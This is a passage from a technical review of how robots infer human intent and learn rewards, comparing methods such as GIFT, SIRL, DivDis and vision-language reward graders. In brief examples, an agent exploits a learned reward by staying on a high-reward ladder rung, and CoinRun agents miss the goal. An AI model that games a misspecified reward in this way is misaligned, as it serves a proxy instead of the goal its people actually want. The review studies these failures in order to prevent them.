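Before the main experiments, Amin and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o inferred the right purposes. They gave it three pairs of trajectories, repeated the inference ten times for each task, and measured the cosine similarity between its answers and the true purpose. Its answers were more similar to the true purpose than a generic sentence such as "the human prefers to move objects" was.

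This check relies on the kind of measure that GIFT is meant to replace. "Pack art supplies" and "leave out art supplies" share most of their words, so an encoder would probably give them a high cosine similarity despite their opposite meanings. A high score shows that the answer is on the right topic, but not that it describes the right behaviour or covers the right range of objects. The generic sentence is also a weak baseline. The matching results are stronger evidence, because a badly wrong intent would usually have produced wrong matches.

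*Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more demanding test, with a benchmark of 290 household preferences, such as where to store perishable food or which chore to do first. A model receives three unlabelled demonstrations and a vague instruction in a new scene, then plans a sequence of actions. The error is the Levenshtein distance between the model's plan and the correct one, which is the minimum number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other.

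In the three test conditions, the model either planned directly from the demonstrations, stated the preference before planning, or received the correct preference. Gemini-3.1-Pro received video, while GPT-5.5 received exact records of the actions and scenes.

| Preference and model | Plans directly | States preference first | Receives correct preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and handling, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 8.72 | 4.28 | 0.16 |
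| Storage and handling, GPT-5.5 | 6.07 | 2.41 | 0.14 |
| Order of tasks, Gemini-3.1-Pro | 24.51 | 12.57 | 10.24 |
| Order of tasks, GPT-5.5 | 21.92 | 12.48 | 9.77 |

The first two columns provide the comparison missing from the GIFT study. Putting the preference into words roughly halved the error, even though the model had the same demonstrations in both conditions. But it did not help EILEV, a smaller video model, whose error on storage and handling was about 12.9 in both conditions.

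For storage and handling, almost all the remaining error came from inferring the wrong preference, since the models planned nearly perfectly once they had the right one. GPT-5.5 made errors even with exact records, so poor vision cannot fully explain them. For task order, most of the remaining error came from planning. GIFT's matching is more like the storage problem, so inferring the wrong intent is probably a greater risk for it than failing to apply the right one. GIFT uses GPT-4o, which is considerably older than the models in this test.

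### Too broad or too narrow

An inferred intent can be about the right topic but too broad or too narrow. In an invented example, a person packs a paintbrush for an art class. The robot later finds a toothbrush, some clay and a calculator, and the person wants only the clay.

| Inferred intent | Toothbrush | Clay | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack brushes | Match | Distractor | Distractor |
| Pack painting supplies | Distractor | Distractor | Distractor |
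| Pack art supplies | Distractor | Match | Distractor |
| Pack things for school | Distractor | Match | Match |

All four intents fit the demonstration, but the first brings back the toothbrush error that GIFT was supposed to prevent. The second is too narrow and leaves out the clay, and the fourth is too broad and includes the calculator.

Reference trajectories can rule out some broad intents. If the reference trajectory includes packing a snack and the person's demonstration does not, "pack everything" no longer fits, but "pack things for school" still might. More varied demonstrations also help. Suppose a house contains 300 things someone might take to school, including all 30 of its art supplies, and people choose at random among the items that suit their purpose. Someone packing art supplies is then ten times as likely to choose any particular art supply as someone packing for school,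 so three such choices favour the narrower purpose by a factor of about 1,000. The evidence is much weaker if the person uses whatever is on the table, because the other school supplies may not have been available.

GIFT does no such calculation. It prompts GPT-4o to be as specific as possible, but also to name categories instead of individual objects. The breadth of the inferred intent therefore depends partly on the prompt's wording and the model's tendencies. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that language models vary unpredictably in this respect, and that GIFT neither measures its confidence nor declines to answer when uncertain.

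Repeating the matching step does not fix a wrong intent, because every repetition uses the same inferred intent. Repetition can make the resulting mistake more consistent. Suppose the model matches the clay correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. The chance that at least six of ten answers are right is then about 97%. If a narrow intent lowers the model's accuracy to 40%, that chance falls to about 17%.

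The harm from each error depends on whether the person wants to obtain the objects or protect them. In a packing task, an intent that is too broad produces false matches, which an agent searching for high scores will seek out. In a coffee-carrying task, an intent that is too narrow is usually worse. A robot that has inferred "avoid laptops" treats a phone as a distractor, removes the penalty for passing over it and may spill coffee on it. An intent that is too broad, such as "avoid all objects", would mostly cause detours.

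### A narrow lesson hidden by good behaviour

A robot can behave correctly even when the intent it has inferred is too narrow or too broad. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) gives the example of a robot that carries coffee past a laptop with a phone beside it. The robot has learned only to avoid the laptop, but its detour also keeps the coffee away from the phone, so the person sees nothing to correct. When someone later removes the laptop, the robot carries the coffee over the phone.

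When the person comments on the robot's behaviour, FLEX, the system in that study, changes the measurements that the reward uses. A language model can add a missing measurement, broaden an existing one, or remove one that doesn't matter. For example, if the person says "don't spill on my phone too", the model can replace distance from laptops with distance from electronic devices. FLEX then refits the reward's weights to demonstrations, whereas GIFT leaves the reward unchanged and changes the objects that enter it.

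In a simple grid world, where a score of 1 means the best possible path and 0 the worst, FLEX scored 0.91 in a scenario that only required broadening "avoid the stove" to "avoid heat sources". A method that could only add measurements scored 0.59, and a language model that rewrote the whole list at once scored 0.72. In separate tests of the individual operations, broadening went wrong in 6 of 105 trials because the model broadened when it shouldn't have, failed to broaden, or chose the wrong category.

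The error rate was low partly because every object came with a short list of properties, and the model could broaden only to those. The laptop and the phone were both listed as "metal" and "electronic", so the model had to choose the right property but did not have to think of "electronic" itself. As with the reweighted features in the earlier example, the method works only if the relevant property is available.

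### Language-guided abstraction

Other systems use a purpose to remove irrelevant objects before learning begins. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, introduced a method called LGA, in which the person states the task in words. It has three steps:

1. Turn the camera image into a list of named objects and their properties.
2. Ask GPT-4 which of them matter for the task.
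3. Produce a new image in which every pixel of a relevant object is 1 and every other pixel is 0.

The robot then learns to copy demonstrations from the simplified images. If the task is to fetch something that can hold water, pans and bowls remain visible and everything else disappears. Two scenes that differ only in an irrelevant object become identical, so the robot cannot learn a false association with that object.

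In simulation, robots that learned from the simplified images succeeded more often than those that learned from ordinary images, at every number of demonstrations from 10 to 50. The simplified images worked about as well as images based on hand-selected features. Eighteen participants spent much less time when the language model selected the features. Robots trained this way also coped better with new colours and added distractors. After learning to fetch a tomato or an apple, they could respond to a request for "a fruit", which they had not heard in training.

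LGA does not have to guess the purpose, but it relies on the person to state it fully. The instruction "Throw away the can" does not mention that the robot should keep away from electronics on the floor. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) extends LGA to infer such preferences. The system looks for two demonstrations that differ noticeably even though LGA produces the same simplified scene for both. It then prompts GPT-4 for an unstated preference that could explain the difference.

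In the most striking example, a walking robot called Spot was trained on demonstrations in which it walked over a shirt but around a drill. It later walked around a laptop, which it had never encountered in training. A drill and a laptop look different, but both are electronic, so this is the kind of transfer GIFT aims for. The evidence from simulation was less clear. The extended method tended to do better across nine preferences, but the difference was statistically significant for only four, and each trained robot was tested in just five scenes.

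Both LGA studies included trials with real camera images, which GIFT's matching did not use. Most of the failures on Spot came from captioning errors, in which the vision system found an object but could not describe it properly. Better vision models should reduce these errors, but the trials show that a system can reason correctly about purposes and still fail because it has the wrong name for an object.

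### Softer use of the language model's answer

GIFT treats each match as certain. If GPT-4o wrongly calls the clay a distractor, the robot gets no reward for packing it, however strongly the demonstrations suggest otherwise. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, give the language model's judgement less authority. Their robot describes a scene with 19 numbers, including the positions of a laptop, a table and a person. A language model marks the numbers that matter for an instruction, and the reward learns from demonstrations with an added penalty:

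penalty = λ · Σ (1 − m_j) · |R(s with number j changed) − R(s)|

Here m_j is 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the model marks the table's position as irrelevant, the reward is penalized for depending on it. But the learned reward can still use the position if the demonstrations clearly show that it matters, which would be impossible if the irrelevant numbers were set to zero.

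The demonstrations can also clarify the instruction. If someone says only "stay away", the language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest one to infer what the person was avoiding. If several explanations fit, it returns all of them, and the reward is trained on each. Hwang and colleagues report up to 15% better performance than earlier methods that combine language and demonstrations, with up to 4.7 times less data. Their method affects how a reward is learned, so it would not by itself determine how an already trained reward treats modelling clay.

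*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) expresses the intent as a short program instead of a sentence. The system infers the program from a few demonstrations, then plans actions that satisfy it in a new scene. Because the program defines success in that scene, the robot does not need to reuse a reward from a matching object. The system can still infer the wrong program, since one or two demonstrations may fit several.

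### Purposes that a language model would not guess

All these methods depend on the language model's predictions of what people usually want. GIFT takes its comparison between preferred and reference trajectories from *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), which states that its method works only when those predictions match the desired behaviour. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* reports the same limitation for personal or counterintuitive preferences.

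GIFT's test purposes were mostly conventional categories with common names, such as art supplies and electronics. Suppose someone packs a paintbrush, a pencil and a sketchbook to return them to a neighbour. GPT-4o would probably infer "pack art supplies", which fits every demonstration. The robot would then pack the person's own clay and leave the neighbour's umbrella behind. The objects' names and appearance don't show who owns them, so a better encoder would not help.

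In such cases, the system needs to recognise that it doesn't know. Peng, Bobu and colleagues have GPT-4 assign a probability to each possible preference, then compute the entropy:

H = −Σ p · log p

Entropy is high when several explanations are about equally likely. If the entropy H exceeds 1, the robot asks the person. Three equally likely explanations would trigger a question, but probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 would not. Entropy was higher for preferences that no one could guess from general knowledge, such as a person's favourite food, than for common ones such as avoiding hot objects.

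Robots that could ask performed better than those that relied on the model's best guess. The 12 participants also found it less frustrating to describe a preference in words than to correct a list of relevant features. But the robot asks only if the model is uncertain. In the borrowed art supplies example, the model could assign "pack art supplies" a probability of 0.95, and the robot would never ask.

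## Asking people what counts as similar

Some methods routinely ask people questions during learning, rather than only when a language model is uncertain. An early version asked people which behaviours were similar and trained an encoder on their answers.

### Picking the two most alike

Bobu and colleagues introduced this approach in SIRL (2023). A person watches three robot trajectories and picks the two that are most similar. Two paths that look quite different can still count as similar if both keep the mug low and far from the laptop. These choices give SIRL its matching pairs, which SimCLR gets from a designer's list of alterations.

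Write P and Q for the chosen trajectories, N for the one left out, and d for the squared distance between two embeddings. Each answer adds this loss:

loss = max(0, d(P, Q) − d(P, N) + α) + max(0, d(Q, P) − d(Q, N) + α)

Each term reaches zero once N is further away than the chosen partner by at least the margin α.

Suppose that α is 1 and that an untrained encoder mostly records the shape of the path. It places P at (0, 0) and Q, which takes a different route, at (2, 0). It places N, which follows nearly the same route as P but passes over the laptop, at (0.5, 0). The squared distances are 4 between P and Q, 0.25 between P and N, and 2.25 between Q and N, so the loss is 4.75 + 2.75 = 7.5. If training moves Q to (0.5, 0) and N to (0, 2), the squared distances become 0.25, 4 and 4.25, and the loss falls to zero.

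SIRL then freezes the encoder and learns a separate reward on top of it for each preference, as in the earlier example of the coffee and the espresso. The similarity questions are not tied to a particular task, because the embedding should capture every feature the person might care about. Align-and-score would benefit less from such an embedding, because it uses the distances directly. For example, someone asked to pick the two most similar items from a paintbrush, a toothbrush and a lump of clay, with no purpose in mind, would probably pick the brushes.

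### Simulated people and real ones

Bobu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people in two environments. One was a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles. In the other, a robot arm moved over a table near a laptop and a person, and each trajectory consisted of 2,037 numbers. The simulated people based all their judgments on four features, such as distance from the laptop, but the robot received only the raw numbers.

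SIRL learned from between 100 and 1,000 similarity answers. The alternatives were:

- a self-supervised encoder that learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories;
- encoders trained on the same number of preference answers, from one simulated person or split among 10 or 50;
- a network with random parameters.

In the grid, SIRL's embedding predicted the four features best, and rewards trained on it were the most accurate on new comparisons. With the robot arm, rewards built on SIRL alone did no better than guessing after 100 answers, but beat every alternative after 1,000. Starting SIRL from the self-supervised encoder improved results in the grid but worsened them with the arm.

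The random network often did better than the encoders trained on preferences. Bobu and colleagues suggest that those encoders had learned features that happened to correlate with the preferences in their training data, which is worse than learning nothing. The random network also kept learning while each new reward was trained, so using it amounted to learning each reward from scratch.

Ten people, most of them with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each about the robot arm. This version had only two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. An encoder trained on all 1,000 answers predicted the features twice as well as the random network. Rewards built on it also predicted the participants' preferences better. The improvement was statistically significant but much smaller than in simulation. It also held for participants whose similarity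 answers the researchers had left out of training, so a new user might not need to answer any questions.

Some participants struggled to weigh height against distance from the laptop. If one trajectory matches a second in height and a third in distance, whether the second or the third is more similar to it depends on which feature the person cares about more. The similarity judgement then includes a preference, which the method was supposed to avoid. Some participants also judged the same trajectories differently from different viewing angles.

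Bobu and colleagues told participants which two features mattered, and they raise this themselves as a more basic doubt about the study. The results therefore show that people can pass on features they have been given, but not that similarity questions can uncover features nobody has named. The random network used no human answers before reward training, so the study can't show whether 1,000 similarity answers are a better use of people's time than 1,000 answers of another kind.

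### When context changes a feature's importance

Later work from the same line of research has mostly asked about named features. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, start from the observation that a robot's distance from a stove matters when the stove is hot and not when it is cold, although the owner's wish for safety is the same in both cases. They split the reward accordingly:

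R(s) = Σ wᵢ · φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(s), s)

Here φᵢ is an ordinary feature, such as closeness to the stove, and φ′ᵢ is a calibrated feature, which adjusts φᵢ to the rest of the situation. The weight wᵢ is how much the person cares about the calibrated feature. Suppose the robot's closeness to the stove is 0.8. The calibrated feature might stay at 0.8 if the stove is hot and drop to 0 if it is cold. With a weight of −5, the penalty is 4 beside the hot stove and 0 beside the cold one. A less cautious owner could have a weight of −1 and use the same calibrated feature.

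A person teaches the robot a calibrated feature by looking at two states and saying in which one the robot better respects that feature, or that there is no difference. The robot uses the "no difference" answers to learn when the feature stops mattering.

In three simulated tasks, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this method with encoders trained on the same number of general preference answers. Rewards built on calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate after 5 to 10 further preference answers, and they needed a tenth as many of these further answers to reach the same accuracy. These counts exclude the 100 to 300 answers that both methods had already used to train their representations. In the tests where context affected only one feature, the new method was also given the identity of that feature in advance. Its advantage was smaller when context affected all three features.

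Twelve people then taught their own preferences for how a robot should carry a utensil. Each answered 50 practice questions and 100 questions about each of two features, in a session of 70 to 90 minutes. They rated the calibrated features above the uncalibrated ones even after only 25 answers, and the ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 answers. The ratings measured how well the learned features matched their preferences, so they don't show how well a robot would behave.

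People disagreed about how the utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six of the 12 had broadly the same preference, and the other six had five different variants of it. Pooling answers, as SIRL did, may therefore work better for learning which features exist than when they matter.

With simulated people and continuous settings, the method sometimes failed to learn that distance from a cold stove is irrelevant, because randomly chosen questions rarely covered such cases. It also needs features that a person can understand and name.

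### Questions about neglected features

Random questions spend much of a person's time on things the demonstrations have already made clear. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for the gaps first. If a robot's distance from the laptop varies widely across demonstrations, the person may not care about it, or may have been too busy keeping the mug upright. Their model of demonstrations separates the two:

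p(trajectory) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ)

The weight θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it while demonstrating. If βᵢ is 0, changing θᵢ doesn't change the probabilities, so no number of such demonstrations can reveal θᵢ.

The robot compares how much each feature varies in the demonstrations with how much it varies in simulations where the person attends to it and in simulations where they don't. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant. The robot then names the neglected feature and asks for more demonstrations.

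Twelve people tried this on a physical robot arm. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot requested more demonstrations without explanation, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. These changes are small. The robot also always named the right feature, but a real system would sometimes name the wrong one. The fitting procedure also gave the named feature extra weight in the explained demonstrations.

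A follow-up from October 2026, *Asking Smarter Questions* by Merker, Walker and Bobu, replaces the extra demonstrations with choices between two trajectories. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people demonstrated carefully and discards what it learned about the neglected ones. It then picks the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulation, the learned reward was 13.0% better than the standard method's after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. In a study with 12 people, correcting the robot's starting beliefs and naming the neglected feature each improved the reward, and doing both improved it most.

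But naming a feature can backfire over a longer series of questions. If people attend only to the laptop, their answers don't show how to balance it against everything else. In simulations with one neglected feature, the reward improved over the first few explained questions and then got worse. One participant liked having a cue, while another was unsure how much to prioritise the feature over the others, which was much the same difficulty the SIRL participants had.

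### Asking where rival rewards disagree

A robot can also look for good questions without a list of named features. It builds several rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well, finds new states where their values differ, and asks about those states.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a version of this for classifying pictures. Their example is a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to tell the animals apart or the backgrounds, and both rules would be right every time. Their method, DivDis, has four steps:

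1. Train one network with several outputs, called heads, each of which must classify the labelled pictures correctly.
2. At the same time, train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on unlabelled pictures from the new environment.
3. Find the new pictures on which the heads disagree most.
4. Get a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that was right most often.

The same idea can apply to packing. Suppose a person has packed a paintbrush and left a snack behind, and two rules fit both choices equally well.

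| New object | "Pack things with handles" | "Pack things used for art" | Worth asking about? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palette knife | Pack | Pack | No |
| Toothbrush | Pack | Leave | Yes |
| Clay | Leave | Pack | Yes |
| Car keys | Leave | Leave | No |

The two rules are independent on these objects, so knowing what one predicts doesn't help to guess what the other predicts. Training the heads only to disagree would not have achieved this, because a head that always predicted the opposite of "pack things with handles" would disagree with that rule about every object but still depend only on handles.

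Lee and colleagues trained DivDis only on photographs of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, then tested it on all four combinations of bird and background. On the combination it handled worst, DivDis was right 82.4% of the time. The better of two separately trained networks, selected in the same way, reached 36.0%. On this task and a similar one with faces, DivDis with four labels from the new environment beat two other methods that used 128. In a simpler test, a single label was enough to choose the right head.

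DivDis did worse than an earlier method on the standard version of the face task, where the misleading correlation is only partial. It reached 55.0% on the worst group, compared with 81.1% for the earlier method. But the earlier method used group labels to choose its settings, and without them it fell to 40.6%. DivDis also needs unlabelled pictures in which the misleading combination breaks down. If every new cow also stood on grass, there would be no pictures on which the heads could learn to make different predictions.

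### One question about a coin

Stuart Armstrong and others use the term concept extrapolation for safely extending a goal learned in one setting to another. In practice this also means generating several possible extensions and choosing among them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied it to a video game in which the player runs through a level and picks up a coin.

During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had shown that agents trained this way tend to run to the end and miss the coin when it is somewhere else, even though their training reward was correct. Varying the coin's position during training made this failure less common, but someone has to foresee the ambiguity to do this.

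Armstrong and colleagues let their agent explore 50 new levels without reward. An algorithm then produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person looked at two pictures, one that scored highly on each reward, and chose the one with the coin. The agent trained on the coin reward in the new levels, and the researchers tested it on 50,000 more.

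| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Maximises the candidate the person chose | 71.70% |

The standard agent had no practice in the new levels, which may explain part of its disadvantage. Comparing the last two rows gives a better estimate of how much the person's answer helped, about six percentage points. The company that owns the algorithm has kept it private, so other researchers can't check how it produced the right candidate.

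One answer was enough because there were only two candidates. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the remaining candidates, so choosing among 1,000 takes at least ten answers. If none of the candidates is right, asking questions will only find the least bad one.

For the robot whose owner was packing a neighbour's art supplies, DivDis would build a rival to "pack art supplies" even if a language model rated that explanation overwhelmingly likely. This makes the robot more likely to ask. But if nothing in the pictures shows who owns the supplies, no head can learn "pack the neighbour's things", and the robot still won't ask the right question.

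### Means and ends

A person's answers can mislead a robot even when the question is good. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste of vegetables, or dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second. It could distinguish the two cases by offering her a healthy ice cream, but not by offering more vegetables.

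The usual way of fitting a reward to comparisons tends to confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that people compare trajectories by the rewards collected along the way. Marklund and colleagues argue that people also consider where a trajectory leaves them:

what the person compares = Σ r + V(last state)

Here r is the true reward and V is the value of a state, the future reward the person expects from it. They prove that if people judge single steps in this way, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals V plus a constant. A state that is useful only as preparation therefore gets a reward of its own.

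Even a small confusion can do a lot of damage. A version of their example has three states: waiting, worth 0; preparation, worth −1; and the goal, worth 20. Each attempt to leave waiting succeeds 1% of the time. From preparation, the agent can stay or go straight to the goal, and from the goal it returns to waiting. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If the learned reward for preparation is 1 instead of −1, the cycle appears to earn 21 / 102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in preparation appears to earn 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible average.

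Marklund and colleagues point to an agent trained on a learned reward in Montezuma's Revenge. It climbed a ladder it needed to finish the level, then stayed on the top rung, where the learned reward was high. They expect this problem when the real goal is hard to revisit and a useful intermediate state is easy to stay in. Their proof of severe damage covers only the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their exact definition of the confusion.

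### When to ask, act or abstain

The methods differ greatly in how many questions people must answer. SIRL used 1,000 answers for two features, while Merker and colleagues used ten comparisons per task and DivDis sometimes needed only one label. But the methods that ask few questions are given much more information at the start, either a list of features or a set of candidates that includes the right one.

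The kind of question also affects how much physical effort people need to answer it. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload ratings with those from the earlier study, in which people moved the robot's arm by hand. The average rating for physical demand was 3.8 for choosing between trajectories and 31.7 for moving the arm. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, a difference that could be due to chance with 12 people in each group.

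Asking a useful question may also require showing the person bad behaviour. The researchers displayed the trajectories in simulation because a physical robot can't safely perform arbitrary ones. Filtering out unsafe trajectories would leave only acceptable behaviour to compare, and rewards fitted to such comparisons tend to score unacceptable behaviour too highly.

Whether a question is worth its cost depends on what a mistake would do. Suppose the robot thinks an object is wanted with probability p. Using a wanted object gains g, using an unwanted one loses h, and asking costs c. If the person's answer is always right and doing nothing is worth 0, then

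act: p · g − (1 − p) · h

ask: p · g − c

Asking beats acting if c is less than (1 − p) · h, and it beats doing nothing if c is less than p · g. For clay that the owner probably wants, with p = 0.8, g = 1 and h = 0.2, asking is worthwhile only if c is less than 0.04, so the robot should usually just pack the clay. For the unchecked scalpel from the earlier example, with p = 0.95, g = 1 and h = 50, acting has an expected value of −1.55, so the robot should ask if c is less than 0.95 and otherwise leave the scalpel alone.

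The calculation is only as accurate as p, and it assumes that the person knows the answer. If the two scalpels also look identical to the surgeon, asking which one to use wastes time, and the robot should abstain until somebody checks the sterilisation record.

When nobody is available to answer, the robot can look for behaviour that does reasonably well under every candidate reward. The CoinRun agent that maximised the average could often do this, because it could pick up the coin on its way to the right-hand end. But maximising the average can also favour a plan that fails under one candidate, since a plan that scores 10 on one and 0 on the other has a higher average than a plan that scores 4 on both. A robot that maximised the lower score would choose the second plan, which is safer if a 0 means coffee on the laptop. If every plan does badly under at least one plausible candidate, and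 waiting does little harm, the robot should wait for the person to come back.

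## Whether larger models close the gap

Most of the errors described so far came from encoders that are small or old by the standards of 2026. GIFT's comparison used encoders from 2018 and 2021. The gap between similarity and what people want might therefore shrink as models grow. The simulated humanoid learned to kneel only with the largest CLIP model, which supports this view.

Engineers have changed their method as well as the size of their models. Many now give a vision-language model an instruction and a video of the robot, and ask whether the robot carried out the instruction. An improvement could come from the new method or from the larger model.

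### From a distance to a verdict

In *VLAW*, the reward comes from the probability that a model gives to the answer "yes" when asked whether the robot completed the task. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, uses the answers "true" and "false" instead. Apart from a small correction, the formula is

p(success) = exp(z₁ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₀ / T))

where z₁ and z₀ are the network's scores for "true" and "false". Chen fits the constant T on separate videos, so that the probabilities match how often attempts really succeed. With Chen's value of 0.9, a lead of 2 for "true" gives a probability of about 0.90.

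One advantage of asking a vision-language model whether a picture matches an instruction, instead of computing their cosine similarity, is that the model processes the picture and the sentence together. The encoders used for cosine similarity summarise each one separately. In Deng's tests, language models were much better at comparing two sentences when they could process both at once.

Cosine similarity also counts partial matches, although an instruction is satisfied only when every part of it is. Suppose the instruction "put the cup on the blue plate" has the embedding (1, 1, 1, 1), whose components represent a robot, a table, a cup and a blue plate. A picture of the cup on a white plate has the embedding (1, 1, 1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 3 / (2 × √3), or about 0.87, even though the picture doesn't satisfy the instruction.

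Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *RoboValue*, tested whether models detect such differences. They paired a video of a successful attempt with its true instruction and four altered ones, each changing the object, the action, the placement or a constraint. A model passed if it gave the video a higher progress score under the true instruction than under any of the altered ones. Random scores would pass about 20% of the time.

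LIV, the image-text encoder that Fu and colleagues used, passed in 6% of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol passed in 47%, Gemini 4 Argon in 50% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 53%. Flora, a vision-language model trained to grade robots, reached 70%. LIV is also older and sees only one frame at a time, so the difference is not due to the verdict alone.

Robo-Dopamine, which estimates progress with the help of a reference demonstration, shows that a recent model can still score attempts mainly by resemblance. In this evaluation, its versions ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 74% to 87% of the time, but passed the altered-instruction test in at most 3% of cases. Changing the instruction left the score unchanged more than half the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that the scores depend mostly on the demonstration.

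Wrong objects were harder to detect than wrong actions. GPT-6.1 Sol preferred the true instruction to one with a different action in 94% of cases, but to one with a different object in only 61%.

### Grading finished attempts

*RoboReward*, released in January 2026, trains vision-language models to grade a finished attempt from 1 (no progress) to 5 (complete success). Most robot recordings show successes, so the researchers made failed examples from them by cutting videos short or by rewriting the instructions so that the robot had followed them only partly or not at all. With the addition of RoboArena, a collection of robot trials that people had graded, this gave 45,072 training examples.

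The test used 2,831 examples that people had checked. It scored each model by mean absolute error, the average gap between the predicted and correct grades. If the correct grades are 5, 3 and 1 and a model predicts 4, 3 and 3, the error is (1 + 0 + 2) / 3 = 1. The table shows some of the 22 models tested, with sizes in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 |
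| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 |

Each RoboReward model started from the Qwen model of the same size. Doubling the size reduced the error, but training on graded attempts reduced it more, and the 4B RoboReward model beat the 8B Qwen model. GPT-5 mini also beat the larger GPT-5.

The manufactured failures helped most, and without them the 4B model's error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Part of this benefit may come from the model's familiarity with the kind of examples in the test, since the researchers made many of them in the same way. On the RoboArena trials, where the failures were natural, training improved the 8B model only from 0.847 to 0.768.

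The researchers also trained a physical robot arm with different rewards and tested each result in 20 trials.

| Reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgement | 75% | 90% |

Here a verdict was good enough to teach two tasks, although the robot learned more from a person's judgement.

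### Success and its usual signs

A model can grade many attempts correctly by relying on signs that usually accompany success. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built the RRM-Bench-1K benchmark to find out when this happens. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. The failures occurred naturally as the robots followed learned policies.

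Annotators marked when the robot met each requirement and when it undid one. The researchers used these marks to compute a reference score for every moment. The score falls when the robot undoes a requirement. They also grouped difficult cases into four suites.

| Suite | Usual sign of success | What may be missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | The right motion | Its effect | The robot wipes with an empty gripper |
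| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | A clean grasp and release | The right object, place or order | A product goes into the wrong basket |
| Persistence/Reversal | A requirement met earlier | The requirement still being met | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over |
| Visibility | A video of the attempt | A view of the result | The camera faces a drawer's front, not its contents |

The study tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised reward models, seven general-purpose vision-language models, and one model that gives probabilities for fixed answers.

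### Picking the best attempt

In 28 of the tasks, some attempts got further than others. For each of these tasks, Liang and colleagues checked whether the attempt with the highest final score was also the most complete. It was in 85% of cases with GPT-6.1 Sol, 82% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 75% with Flora, compared with 44% for an attempt chosen at random.

The scores also worked as a filter. Of the attempts Robometer ranked in the top tenth, all were complete successes, as were 93% of those in RoboReward's top tenth, compared with 47% of a random selection.

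A harder test used 34 failed attempts from the first two suites. Liang and colleagues counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median for successful attempts at the same task. Flora scored 3% of the failures that high, GPT-6.1 Sol 6% and Robometer 9%, but VLAC-8B, another specialised model, scored 72% that high. At least in this small sample, the best models' scores for finished attempts therefore do depend on whether the attempt succeeded.

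Choosing among recorded attempts is a less demanding test of a reward than training a robot on it. Robometer did well in all of these tests, but robots trained on it in Luo and colleagues' study opened the wrong drawer more often.

### Scoring each moment

The results were much worse for moment-by-moment scores, which many training methods need. Liang and colleagues tested whether a model's score rose and fell with the reference score from one second to the next. They queried the general-purpose models in two ways. In a pair query, they showed the model two frames and asked whether the second was closer to the goal or further from it. In a sequence query, they showed it the whole video and asked for a completion score at each second.

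The reference rose in about 90% of the 17,381 changes tested, so a model that always predicted a rise would be right about 90% of the time. The researchers therefore computed separate F1 scores for rises and falls and averaged them to get macro-F1. A model that always predicted a rise would have an F1 of about 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, giving a macro-F1 of 0.474. Nine of the 18 specialised models tested with a single camera scored below that.

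The models' clearest weakness was detecting falls after the robot put an object in the wrong place. A model that predicted falls at random would catch every kind equally often, so Liang and colleagues compared how often each model caught each kind with how often it predicted a fall overall. After the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly, every general-purpose model predicted falls more often than it did overall, by 10 to 36 percentage points. After the robot put something in the wrong place, the difference was never more than 4 points. Robometer did better, at 19 points, but no specialised model caught more than half of these falls. The sample contained only 54 of them.

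In one video, the robot released a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5's score kept rising until it reached full completion.

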